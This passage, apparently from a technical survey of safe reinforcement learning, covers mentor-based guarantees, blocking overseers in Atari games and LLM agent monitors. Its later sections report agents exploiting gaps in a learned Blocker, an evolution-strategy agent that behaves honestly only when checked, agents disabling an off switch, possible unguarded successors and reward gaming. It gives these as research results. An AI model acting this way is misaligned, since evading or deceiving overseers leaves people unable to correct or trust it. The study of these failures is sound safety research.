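This works for average regret. A single agent's total risk stays bounded but cannot vanish. In one dimension, ignoring logarithms, each phase adds about 0.84 (2^(−1/4)) times as much risk as the one before. However many phases follow, the total never exceeds about 6.3 times the risk of the first phase. In ten dimensions, the limit is about 32 times.

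A designer could therefore make the first phase long enough to keep the added risk below any chosen δ for the agent's entire life, while the query rate still falls to zero. This would give lifetime safety relative to the mentor with probability 1−δ but, like the theorem, it depends on the assumptions holding exactly.

### How the premises could fail

The agent needs the exact distance from the current state to the nearest stored example, but it doesn't need to know L or the n numbers that describe a state. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a program that recognises when an input is unlike those seen before, and they call building one a major open problem. In *Avoiding Catastrophe* they add that nobody knows whether standard detectors measure a distance for which local generalisation holds. A detector that responds to unusual-looking images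 might not flag an X-ray with a slightly larger spot, even if that difference matters.

The proof leaves very little room for such errors. In the one-dimensional example, the added risk over a million steps was about 3%. If the detector wrongly treats a single state as familiar, and the agent then takes an action with a 10% chance of catastrophe, that step more than triples the total. A false alarm only leads to an unnecessary query, so a designer should prefer a detector that errs on the side of asking. It is also hard to train a detector on the dangers themselves, because the agent may have to enter irreversible states first, as it did in the work of Xie and colleagues.

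The theorem also assumes full observability, meaning that the mentor's action depends only on the state the agent observes. The plant with the hidden pressure gauge violates this assumption. If the algorithm were run there, it would find a stored example at distance zero in which the mentor opened the valve, so the agent would open the valve without asking whenever the default learner proposed it. The assumption also excludes a mentor whose choices vary for no visible reason, although Kosoy's theorem allows such a mentor as long as every choice is safe.

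The agent must also know a learnable class that contains the mentor's policy. This is a realizability assumption about the mentor instead of the world, which is an advantage because the agent no longer needs a correct model of physics or of other people. But nobody can write down a class of policies that certainly includes a surgeon's judgement, and a class broad enough to plausibly include it would probably have a very large VC dimension. With d = 1,000, the one-dimensional bound on average regret falls below 1% only after about 10²⁷ steps, even if L and all other constants are 1.

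A large class also requires a lot of computation. The version of the algorithm that Plaut and colleagues write out tracks a finite set of representative policies, guaranteed to number at most (41T)^d. For d = 5 and a million steps, that limit is about 10³⁸. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and point to existing methods that might avoid listing the policies explicitly.

The smoothness assumption excludes some ordinary machines. If a robot arm always moves to exactly the commanded position, its next state is deterministic, and with infinitely many possible positions, no fixed baseline makes it smooth. The theorem then requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which even simple thresholds lack. It is still an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough against fully adversarial inputs in the survival problem.

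### Matching the mentor and surpassing the mentor

Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even if its mentor rarely takes the best action, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent only learns to do about as well as its mentor. In the earlier problem with five safe actions, only one of which gives a reward, if the mentor always takes one of the other four, the agent copies it, never gets a reward and still has zero regret. The agent could easily do better by trying the other actions, but its algorithm ignores rewards even when the agent could observe them.

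Because the goal is less ambitious, the safety condition can be weaker. Unlike Kosoy's mentor, this one may take risks, and the agent ends up with roughly the same risks.

The two results also differ greatly in how often the agent must ask for help. In one dimension, both have total regret of order T^(3/4), but the number of queries grows as T^(1/4) in Kosoy's theorem and as T^(3/4) here. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32 queries under Kosoy's theorem and about 32,000 here. In Kosoy's setting, one answer can rule out a hypothesis about the whole world, and so settle what is safe in states far from where the agent asked. An agent that relies on similarity can apply an answer only within a distance ε, and must ask again beyond it.

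## Guarantees that do not assume a Markov world

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help when it is too far from every state it has asked about, so it needs a reliable measure of distance between states. Two other designs do not use states. In their setting, what happens next may depend on everything that has happened since the start, so only the full history of actions, observations and rewards completely describes the present.

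Both designs also use novelty as a substitute for a list of all possible catastrophes, which nobody can write. The catastrophe, whatever it is, has not happened yet, so an agent that never makes anything happen for the first time will not cause it. The agent leaves new events to a mentor, and both safety arguments assume that the mentor would never cause the catastrophe. A robot that learned in January to drive across a frozen lake would treat the first crossing in March as new and let the mentor decide.

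Taken literally, this rule would stop the agent from doing anything, because every moment is new in some respect. Each design therefore needs a way to decide which new events matter, and most of the guarantees' drawbacks come from this requirement.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter designed the earlier agent in 2020. It starts with a countable list of world-models, which could include every world that a computer program can simulate, and gives each a prior probability that it updates by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

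Suppose the delivery robot is considering a shortcut, and values range from 0 to 1. A model with probability 90% gives the shortcut a value of 0.9, and another with probability 8% gives it 0.1. Both give the usual road 0.8. An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over its models and take the shortcut. With β = 0.95, the robot keeps both models, so the shortcut is worth 0.1 in the worst case and the robot stays on the road. With β = 0.85, it keeps only the first model and takes the shortcut.

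Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it also has a mentor. At each step it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates the value of acting like that mentor in that world. It defers to the real mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the mentor gets control 5% of the time when the calculated value is 0.1 higher than the agent's worst-case value. The agent also defers whenever every available policy has a worst-case value of 0.

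Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of a query tends to zero. Neither result includes a convergence rate. The first has the same loophole as Mentee's guarantee, since it can hold even if the agent causes a disaster early on.

The agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However high β is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. This example answers a question Cohen and Hutter had raised by showing that a very pessimistic agent need not become indistinguishable from its mentor. An observer running a statistical test would eventually be almost certain that the mentor was not making the choices.

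### Why the pessimist leaves firsts to the mentor

The safety theorem is about events, where an event is any property of the history up to and including the latest action, such as "the robot is driving onto the lake in March". For any event E, we can imagine a copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before E happens can distinguish this copy from the true world.

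As long as the agent keeps this doomed copy among its models, any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will choose another action if it can and otherwise defer. For the same reason, triggering E cannot be a useful step in any of its plans.

The guarantee can fail only if the doomed copy drops out of the set of kept models. The copy's probability is a fixed fraction of the true world's until E happens, and Bayesian updating rarely turns far against the truth. The chance that the agent's belief in the true world ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. From this, Cohen and Hutter deduce that the probability of the agent ever causing E for the first time is at most

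(1−β) / w(E),

where w(E) is the prior probability of the doomed copy. This bound covers the agent's entire life. For any one event that the mentor would never cause, it gives lifetime safety with probability 1−δ.

The theorem covers an event E only if the doomed copy is on the agent's list. If the list contains all world-models that run in polynomial time, for example, some program must be able to check for E within a similar time limit, though nobody has to write that program or know what E is.

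The required pessimism is extreme. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and adding the doom clause makes it 2²⁰ times less probable. To keep the risk below 1%, 1−β must be at most 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent assigns the true world a much higher probability by the time it starts acting. If that period raised the probability to one half, 1−β could be 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, so β would still be about 99.9999995%.

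Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would still be useful, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. But the theorem requires far more than 99% pessimism, and fewer patterns are that certain. In a forum post about the design, Cohen acknowledges that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to exceed human performance. He says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism it needs.

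Pessimism may also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an agent has one model in which its reward is the number typed on a keyboard, and another in which its reward is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values this plan no more highly than it would under the second model alone, and the plan would presumably not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation and don't claim to have proved it.

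### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect by changing only the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The agent is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable worlds. The prior favours simple worlds by giving a world that takes n bits to program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes worlds with rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent is getting high rewards, it therefore sees little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.

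At each step t, the agent works as follows:

1. It calculates the highest expected value it could achieve by its own choices. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
2. In either case, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for the next ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.
3. If no mentor is in control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

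With γ = 0.99, the random takeover at step one million has a probability of 1% and lasts about 230 steps.

The first rule is cautious. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to every future reward being −L, and otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Its value, normalised to an average per step, is 1−(L+1)p, which is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L+1). With L = 2²⁰, the agent hands over control if it assigns permanent disaster a probability of even one in 524,000. If it believed that rewards could never fall below 0, the same probability of disaster would hardly affect its decisions.

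An event that happens for the first time raises p because here too the prior contains copies of the world in which that event makes every later reward −L, and the agent can't yet rule them out. Their weight depends on how many bits it takes to specify the moment when the rules change.

### Measuring how new a moment is

This number of bits is the moment's stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment. Vovk and Pavlovic introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016). In *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017), Andreev, Posobin and Shen compare the program to directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit 48,213" requires a long number, while "take the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. They do not allow "take the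 last exit before the bridge", because a driver at that exit can't yet know that the bridge comes next.

A moment has low stopping complexity if a short rule can distinguish it from everything before it. A short rule can pick out the robot's first crossing of the lake in March, but for most steps of an ordinary working day, the rule would have to include something like the full step number. Andreev and colleagues point out that fewer than 2ⁿ moments in any history can have a complexity below n, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits and each can halt at only one moment in a given history.

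The measure doesn't always match what people would call new. Step 1,000,000 counts as unusual even if nothing happens then, because it has a short description. The prior gives noticeable weight to worlds whose rules change at that step, and if L is large enough, the agent hands over control because of those worlds.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result uses K(E), the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the history whether event E has just happened. There is a constant C, the same for every event and every L, such that if

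L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent's own choices never trigger E until a mentor has triggered it. The agent needs no description of E, and the guarantee holds for all sufficiently simple events at once.

This result holds with certainty if a computer calculates these values exactly. Cohen and Hutter's bound allows a small probability of failure, which is larger when the true world has a lower prior probability. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof does not use that prior probability, and it works even if the true world is not on the agent's list.

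The guarantee weakens as an event recurs. The agent can trigger E for the nth time only if n·log²(n+1) is greater than L/2^(K(E)+C), where the logarithm is to base 2. If L is 1,024 times 2^(K(E)+C), the agent's own choices cannot cause any of the first 37 occurrences. The theorem does not rule out the agent causing later ones.

### What the protection costs the mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen bound the number of times the agent defers for safety. Their argument relies on real rewards never being negative. Whenever the agent expects a negative reward, it is wrong, and the models responsible lose weight. If the true world has prior probability w, the probabilities the agent gives to a negative reward at the next step have an expected sum of at most ln(1/w) over its lifetime. For rewards s steps ahead, the limit is s·ln(1/w).

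The agent's value can fall to −1 only if the discounted average of these probabilities is at least 1/L. Combining the limits for every s gives an expected number of safety deferrals of at most

L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w).

If L = 2²⁰, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is 1,048,576 × 100 × 69.3, or about 7.3 billion deferrals. At one decision per second, that many deferrals would take 230 years of the mentor's time. The bound does not grow with the agent's running time, so the share of steps with a safety deferral tends to zero.

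But L = 2²⁰ covers only events for which K(E)+C is at most 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. A program that recognises when an operator has been deceived or a power grid sabotaged would surely need thousands of bits. Each additional bit doubles both the required L and the bound on deferrals.

The bound is an upper limit, and the real number of deferrals could be much smaller. But the safety result also implies a minimum. "The agent takes any action at all" is itself an event with a very short program, and it happens for the nth time at step n. By the formula for repeated events, the mentor must choose every action until t·log²(t+1) exceeds L divided by a constant. Setting all constants to their most convenient values gives these figures, again with γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰:

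| Longest program covered | L | Steps the mentor must take first | Upper bound on safety deferrals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 6,500 | 7 × 10⁹ |
| 40 bits | 10¹² | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10³³ |

At one step per second, protection against 40-bit events requires the mentor to take every action for the first 38 years. For 100-bit events, that period is far longer than the age of the universe. Better proofs could lower the numbers in the last column, but those in the column before it follow from the safety guarantee itself. An agent with this prior has to treat so many short descriptions as potential dangers that for a long time every step matches one of them.

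### How well the agent performs

The performance theorem bounds the number of steps at which some mentor, taking over from the agent's current position, would do better than the agent by at least ε. For every ε above 0, the expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The comparison includes every mentor that the agent has a reasonable chance of choosing for its random takeovers, so the agent has to keep up with whichever of them is best at the time. Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent had only one mentor, and its guarantee gave no rate of convergence.

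A Bayesian agent's confidence that no future reward will be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function, which was one obstacle to proving a convergence rate. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this by using the agent's confidence about the near future, since an agent that discounts rewards gives little weight to the distant future.

This theorem has the same loophole because the comparison starts from the agent's current position. Only the safety theorem gives assurance against an early disaster.

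The random takeovers add to the mentor's work. With γ = 0.99, they take up at most 52% of the first billion steps and 7% of the first trillion. The theorem's constants are also very large because they grow with L². With a single mentor and the same values of L and w as before, the bound on the average squared shortfall stays above 1, the shortfall's trivial maximum, for about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. Like Kosoy's bound, it cannot be used to estimate how long a real agent would take.

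### From ideal agents to real ones

No program can run Golden Handcuffs exactly, because expected values under a prior over all computable worlds are uncomputable. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it is practical only if the list of world-models is very simple. Restricting Golden Handcuffs to events that a program can check quickly would make it computable, though still very slow.

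Both agents still depend on realizability. This is a mild assumption if the list contains every computable world, but a list short enough to use will probably leave out the real one. That omission would undermine both safety and performance for Cohen and Hutter's agent. For Golden Handcuffs, it would undermine the bounds on regret and deferrals, so the agent might be safe but keep asking for help indefinitely.

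Dropping the Markov assumption does not solve the problem of the hidden pressure gauge either. Both papers model the mentor's choices as depending only on the history that the agent also sees, which excludes a mentor who can read a gauge the agent cannot. The mentor has opened the valve many times, so opening it again is not new, and the agent can burst the pipe without violating either theorem. The Golden Handcuffs agent might hand over control after the pipe bursts, because a burst pipe is new, but that would be too late to prevent the damage.

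A Bayesian learner without pessimism can become less cautious in new situations. Developers often train language models for reward while penalising them for straying from a base model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, this penalty barely restrains an agent once something simple and unprecedented has happened. The imitator assigns some probability to people behaving strangely in a new situation, so strange behaviour incurs little penalty. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, an agent playing a teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because each empty exchange earned half a point and left room for more exchanges. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when its plausible models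 disagree, but nobody has a practical algorithm for it yet.

AIXI Labs, a research organisation that builds on Cohen's conservative agents, hopes to adapt them to systems based on language models and expects this to require new machine-learning science. A commenter on its announcement doubted that such systems are becoming more like AIXI. Developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, usually over short episodes, whereas AIXI pursues reward itself over its whole future. If the commenter is right, a safety result for AIXI may address a problem that practical systems don't have and miss some of their actual problems.

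Novelty is also an imperfect substitute for danger. The agents are as cautious about a first cure for a disease as about a first poisoning. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent will never reach an achievement that is beyond all the mentors if a program simple enough for the chosen L can recognise it. They suggest more capable or adventurous mentors, perhaps including AI systems formally verified to be safe. This would allow more useful new outcomes, but somebody would have to establish that those mentors are safe.

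Another danger is that the agent builds a successor without the same safeguards. When the agent's own expected value drops and a mentor takes over, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor. In principle, a large enough L would cover the event of building the first such successor. In practice, if mentors routinely write and launch programs, the agent has plenty of precedent for doing the same, and a program that could pick out the one dangerous launch might be very long. The agent might also have a reason to build such a successor, because it plans as if no mentor will interrupt it and could learn from experience that interruptions reduce its reward. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to resist this better than an agent with an external off switch, because the agent's own loss of confidence triggers the mentor's takeover. However, they have no proof, and they list preventing unsafe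 successors as future work.

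## Recognising a catastrophe and merely avoiding one

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent are safe only if their mentors would never cause the catastrophe in question. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter instead summarised the assumption as the human's ability to recognise which actions lead to catastrophes. That summary covers at least four requirements, and a person can meet some but not others.

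The most demanding form of oversight is to judge every action the agent proposes. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) give this job to an overseer who can block actions.

Kosoy's mentor must avoid catastrophic actions in every state, including those where the agent never asks for help, but does not judge anyone else's proposals. With the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs, safety depends only on what the mentor does while in control. The mentor then has to know one safe action, and Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this does not require recognising every catastrophic one. Plaut and colleagues' mentor may even take risks, since their agent only has to be about as safe as the mentor, so somebody must decide whether the mentor's risk is acceptable.

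| What the human must do | Who relies on it | What a human error leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge every action the agent proposes | Abel and colleagues; Saunders and colleagues | The catastrophic action goes ahead |
| Never take a catastrophic action, in any state | Kosoy | The agent may take the same action without asking |
| Know one safe action when in control | Cohen and Hutter; Ebtekar and Cohen | The mentor causes the catastrophe, and the agent may later repeat it |
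| Be no more dangerous than people will accept | Plaut and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues (Mentee and BoMAI) | The guarantee allows the agent the same risk |

### Why it is harder to judge than to refrain

Suppose a hospital stocks 300 drugs, and one combination of three is fatal. Nobody has discovered this, and any two of the three are harmless together. A pharmacist who chooses every prescription from 500 well-tested combinations, which do not include the fatal one, is a perfectly safe mentor.

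Now suppose a program proposes the prescriptions and the pharmacist only approves or rejects them. There are about 4.5 million possible combinations of three drugs, and the program searches them for the one that relieves symptoms fastest. If the fatal combination relieves symptoms before it kills, the program will probably propose it eventually. The pharmacist checks each pair of drugs, finds nothing wrong and approves the prescription.

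The pharmacist knows the same things in both roles. Cohen and Hutter remark that a mentor who intervenes to prevent disasters may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one, even if the sequence is so complex that the mentor would never wander into it. A mentor can avoid unknown dangers by habit, but a judge has to assess whatever the program's search finds. The pharmacist could reject everything outside the 500 familiar combinations, but then the program could never discover a better treatment. Habit doesn't always prevent harm either, because if the program has already given a patient two of the drugs, the pharmacist might unknowingly add the third. Kosoy's condition covers that state too.

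One advantage of judging is that it takes less skill than acting. A passenger who cannot drive can still see that the car is about to run a red light. Recovery policies take over when an agent is likely to enter an unsafe state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes them as especially useful when the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best policy.

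Abel and colleagues analyse an overseer whose estimate of every action's long-run value is wrong by at most β, and who blocks any action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The overseer never blocks the optimal action, because errors can make it look at most 2β worse than another. Any other action the overseer allows is at most 4β worse than optimal.

They state the same limit for the agent's whole future, but their proof covers only a single mistake followed by optimal behaviour. For the delivery robot with a horizon of 100 trips, always taking the safe route is worth 8,000 points, and one trip through the crowd followed by safe trips is worth about 7,930. An overseer whose estimates are off by up to 20 points, a quarter of a per cent of 8,000, might see a gap of only 30 and allow the trip, because the limit for blocking is 40. Each such trip loses the robot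 about 70 points, which is within the promised 80. But if the overseer allows it every time, the robot will almost certainly end up wrecked, and the total loss is about 3,520 points.

### Human overseers in three Atari games

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a simplified version of Pong, with a short program in place of the human. Saunders and colleagues then tested it with real people, and defined a catastrophic action as one the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, rather than one that leads into a trap. A danger the overseer doesn't know about, such as the pharmacist's fatal combination, therefore doesn't count as a catastrophe.

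Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose one outcome to avoid in each of three games:

- *Pong*: the agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen.
- *Space Invaders*: the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- *Road Runner*: the agent loses a life on Level 1, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers for just over four hours of slowed-down play. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead and penalised the agent. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions, accepting some false alarms so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, at full speed.

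Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

For comparison, other agents were penalised for catastrophes but had no Blocker to take over from the human. Xie and colleagues use a similar penalty, giving every irreversible state a constant reward below the lowest ordinary one. In the Atari games, penalties greatly reduced the number of catastrophes but never eliminated them. In Pong, catastrophes persisted because of forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. The agent stopped attempting that action only when the researchers switched off learning and made it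 always choose its most probable action. A blocking overseer must therefore stay as long as the agent keeps learning, whereas the theorems about mentors allow requests for help to become rare.

### Where the Blocker failed

An agent playing Road Runner can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than on the harder Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise this position because it looks different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths became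 20 times rarer but did not stop.

An agent that gains from a catastrophe is in effect searching for gaps in the overseer's judgement. When this was tested in Pong, the Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering it, but the Blocker only had to recognise how low the paddle was.

Testing such a network on examples gives limited assurance. The Pong data contained 120 catastrophes. If a network caught all of another 120, that would show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 2.5%. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 catastrophes with no misses. At the pace of the Pong experiment, a human would need 46 days of continuous work to label enough frames. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test, and a learning agent keeps producing new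 situations.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time by multiplying the number of catastrophes needed for training by the observations per catastrophe and the seconds per observation. For Pong, this is 120 × 166 × 0.8 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The time was this short because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

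The estimate is worse for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the oversight would take a year or more. At their Pong speed of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years of continuous work.

They suggest using agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes early on, which would save time but give the human more chances to miss one. They also suggest letting the human rest until the agent approaches an unfamiliar state. Plaut and colleagues' agent works this way, but only because it has an exact measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

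### Disasters that become unavoidable several steps earlier

In all three games, the researchers chose catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment. Other disasters become unavoidable earlier. A Pong player often loses a point because of an error made hundreds of frames before, and Abel and colleagues mention a car with too much momentum to brake in time. If a catastrophe means entering a trap, the car's catastrophe happens when its stopping distance first exceeds the distance to the obstacle, so an overseer who waits until a crash looks imminent intervenes too late.

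*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes being safe now from "persistent safety", which means the agent will always have a safe action available. Judging single actions is enough only if the overseer considers whether each action preserves persistent safety.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the problem with a simulated puck that has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck moves at most 0.025 units per step. In one version it can stop in a single step, while in the other it can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so from top speed it needs 13 steps and about 0.15 units to stop. An adaptation of Saunders and colleagues' method, which checked only the next action, worked for the first puck but failed for the second.

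In Xu and colleagues' own method, humans only label whether a state is itself a catastrophe, and a group of neural networks learns to imitate the labels. The agent also learns a model of how the puck moves. Before each action, it uses this model to predict the next several steps under its current policy. If the networks rate any predicted state as too dangerous, a planner chooses a different action. This nearly eliminated catastrophes for both pucks. In three other tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged robot, it led to fewer catastrophes than checking only the next action.

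Labelling took the humans only three to five hours, because seeing that a puck is in the forbidden area takes no foresight. The difficulty now lies in the learned model and the length of the forecast. At full speed, a five-step forecast covers 0.125 units, which is too short for the slow-braking puck, while a seven-step forecast covers 0.175 units, which is long enough. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to understand the task well enough to choose the length, but they prove no safety guarantee.

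*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) states the assumption behind such forecasts, which is that once a disaster has become unavoidable, it always happens within some fixed number of steps. A planner with a perfect model can then avoid reaching that point by looking at least that many steps ahead. For a chemical that causes illness 20 years after exposure, the forecast would have to cover 20 years.

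A mentor can avoid a catastrophe without being able to predict it. A driver who habitually brakes early, for example, never reaches the point where a crash is unavoidable, and doesn't need to know where that point is. Kosoy's proof also holds when the harm is delayed, because long-run value includes harm that appears late.

### AI monitors as blocking overseers

Much of the later work reduces the need for human attention by giving the judgement to a machine. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, a second learning agent decides when to take over from the first and when to hand back control, and a human remains only as a last safeguard.

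Developers of AI agents built on language models use other language models to check the agents' actions before they run. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor to let an action proceed, ask for clarification or stop it. Their training data mark three points: the first visible sign of danger, the action that breaks a rule, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. With these labels, they can reward the monitor for intervening neither too early nor too late. For example, a monitor that objects as soon as an agent opens a file of personal data is too early, and would block an authorised report.

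They compared monitors on 4,033 recorded tasks from five benchmarks, counting how many harmful runs each failed to stop in time and how many harmless ones it left alone:

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Harmless runs left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| StepSafe (larger version) | 21.7% | 74.8% |
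| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |

The two monitors that missed the fewest harmful runs did so by interrupting most of the harmless work. None of the monitors is nearly reliable enough to serve as a blocking overseer. If a monitor has an independent 18% chance of missing each harmful run, the chance that it misses at least one of ten harmful runs is 86%. The test may also be too easy, because the runs were recorded and the agents could not adapt to the monitor as the Road Runner agent did. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marked the critical steps in the training data, so the monitor may not learn to recognise dangers that this model overlooks.

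Some monitors for language-model agents also use forecasts. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that separately scores the immediate danger of an action and the risk accumulated over the run so far, since a harmless-looking step may contribute to later harm. However, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more heavily on predictions did not by itself make agents safer or more effective. Violations still occurred later in a run after checks had confirmed the predictions for individual actions.

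### How learners respond when someone overrides them

The agents in the Atari experiments received a penalty whenever the overseer blocked them, so they had a reason to avoid being blocked, but avoiding blocks is not the same as doing the job well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose overseer stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid these interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed.

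Only the expert's policy avoids all interventions if the overseer stops every action that differs from the expert's, but many useless policies also avoid them if the overseer stops only one disastrous action. An overseer who blocks only catastrophes therefore teaches the agent little about the task, whereas a mentor's answers also show it what to do. To address this, Pronovost and colleagues started with an imperfect policy that already contained some knowledge of the task and changed it only as much as the interventions required, and their agent landed successfully.

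Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied overrides without a penalty. The agent proposes an action, the overseer may substitute another, and the agent learns from the action that was carried out. Whether the agent tries to get round the overseer depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action in the next state, even if the overseer would never allow that next action. It therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, and has no incentive to avoid interventions. Sarsa, also standard, uses the action actually taken next, including any substitution by the overseer, so it learns to avoid situations where overrides reduce its reward. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn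 the most reward, so they take full account of the overseer and exploit any weakness in the oversight.

Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms in a small test. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and in either it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 points and the exploit earns 1. In the real task, honest work earns 2 and the exploit earns 3. If the agent chooses the real task, the overseer checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would use the exploit there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

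In all 100 training runs, Q-learning chose the real task, tried to cheat and was caught. Sarsa retreated to the simulation and cheated there. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task, which earned the full 3 points. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable even though it earned less, because its failed attempts to cheat show the overseer that the reward is flawed.

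An agent that ignores overrides can also ignore damage to itself. In another test, drinking whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning drank the whisky, because it treated the random actions as overrides, while Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. In a test with an off switch the agent could disable, Q-learning left the switch alone, while the other two disabled it.

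The convergence result for Q-learning also requires every action to be carried out infinitely often in every state. An overseer that blocks every catastrophic action prevents this. Without a penalty, the agent's value estimate for such an action never changes. If the estimate starts high, the agent may keep proposing the action forever, so the overseer could never stop watching.

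## Actions and dangers beyond the overseer's understanding

Kosoy's theorem needs a sane mentor, meaning one who is safe in every state that can occur. People's record of avoiding disaster comes from situations they got into by themselves, but a capable agent can bring about states that no person would have reached alone. The agent might also impair the mentor's judgement or falsify its own rewards. If a danger exists before the agent acts, a mentor who only avoids making things worse may not be enough.

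### Taking over a half-built reactor

Kosoy's July 2018 research agenda included delegation to a mentor. A commenter on the agenda asked why anyone should assume a mentor who can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take optimal ones. The commenter argued that to know which actions are catastrophic, the mentor would have to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world, and wondered whether Kosoy was proposing a high degree of transparency or a way to build up good judgement in stages.

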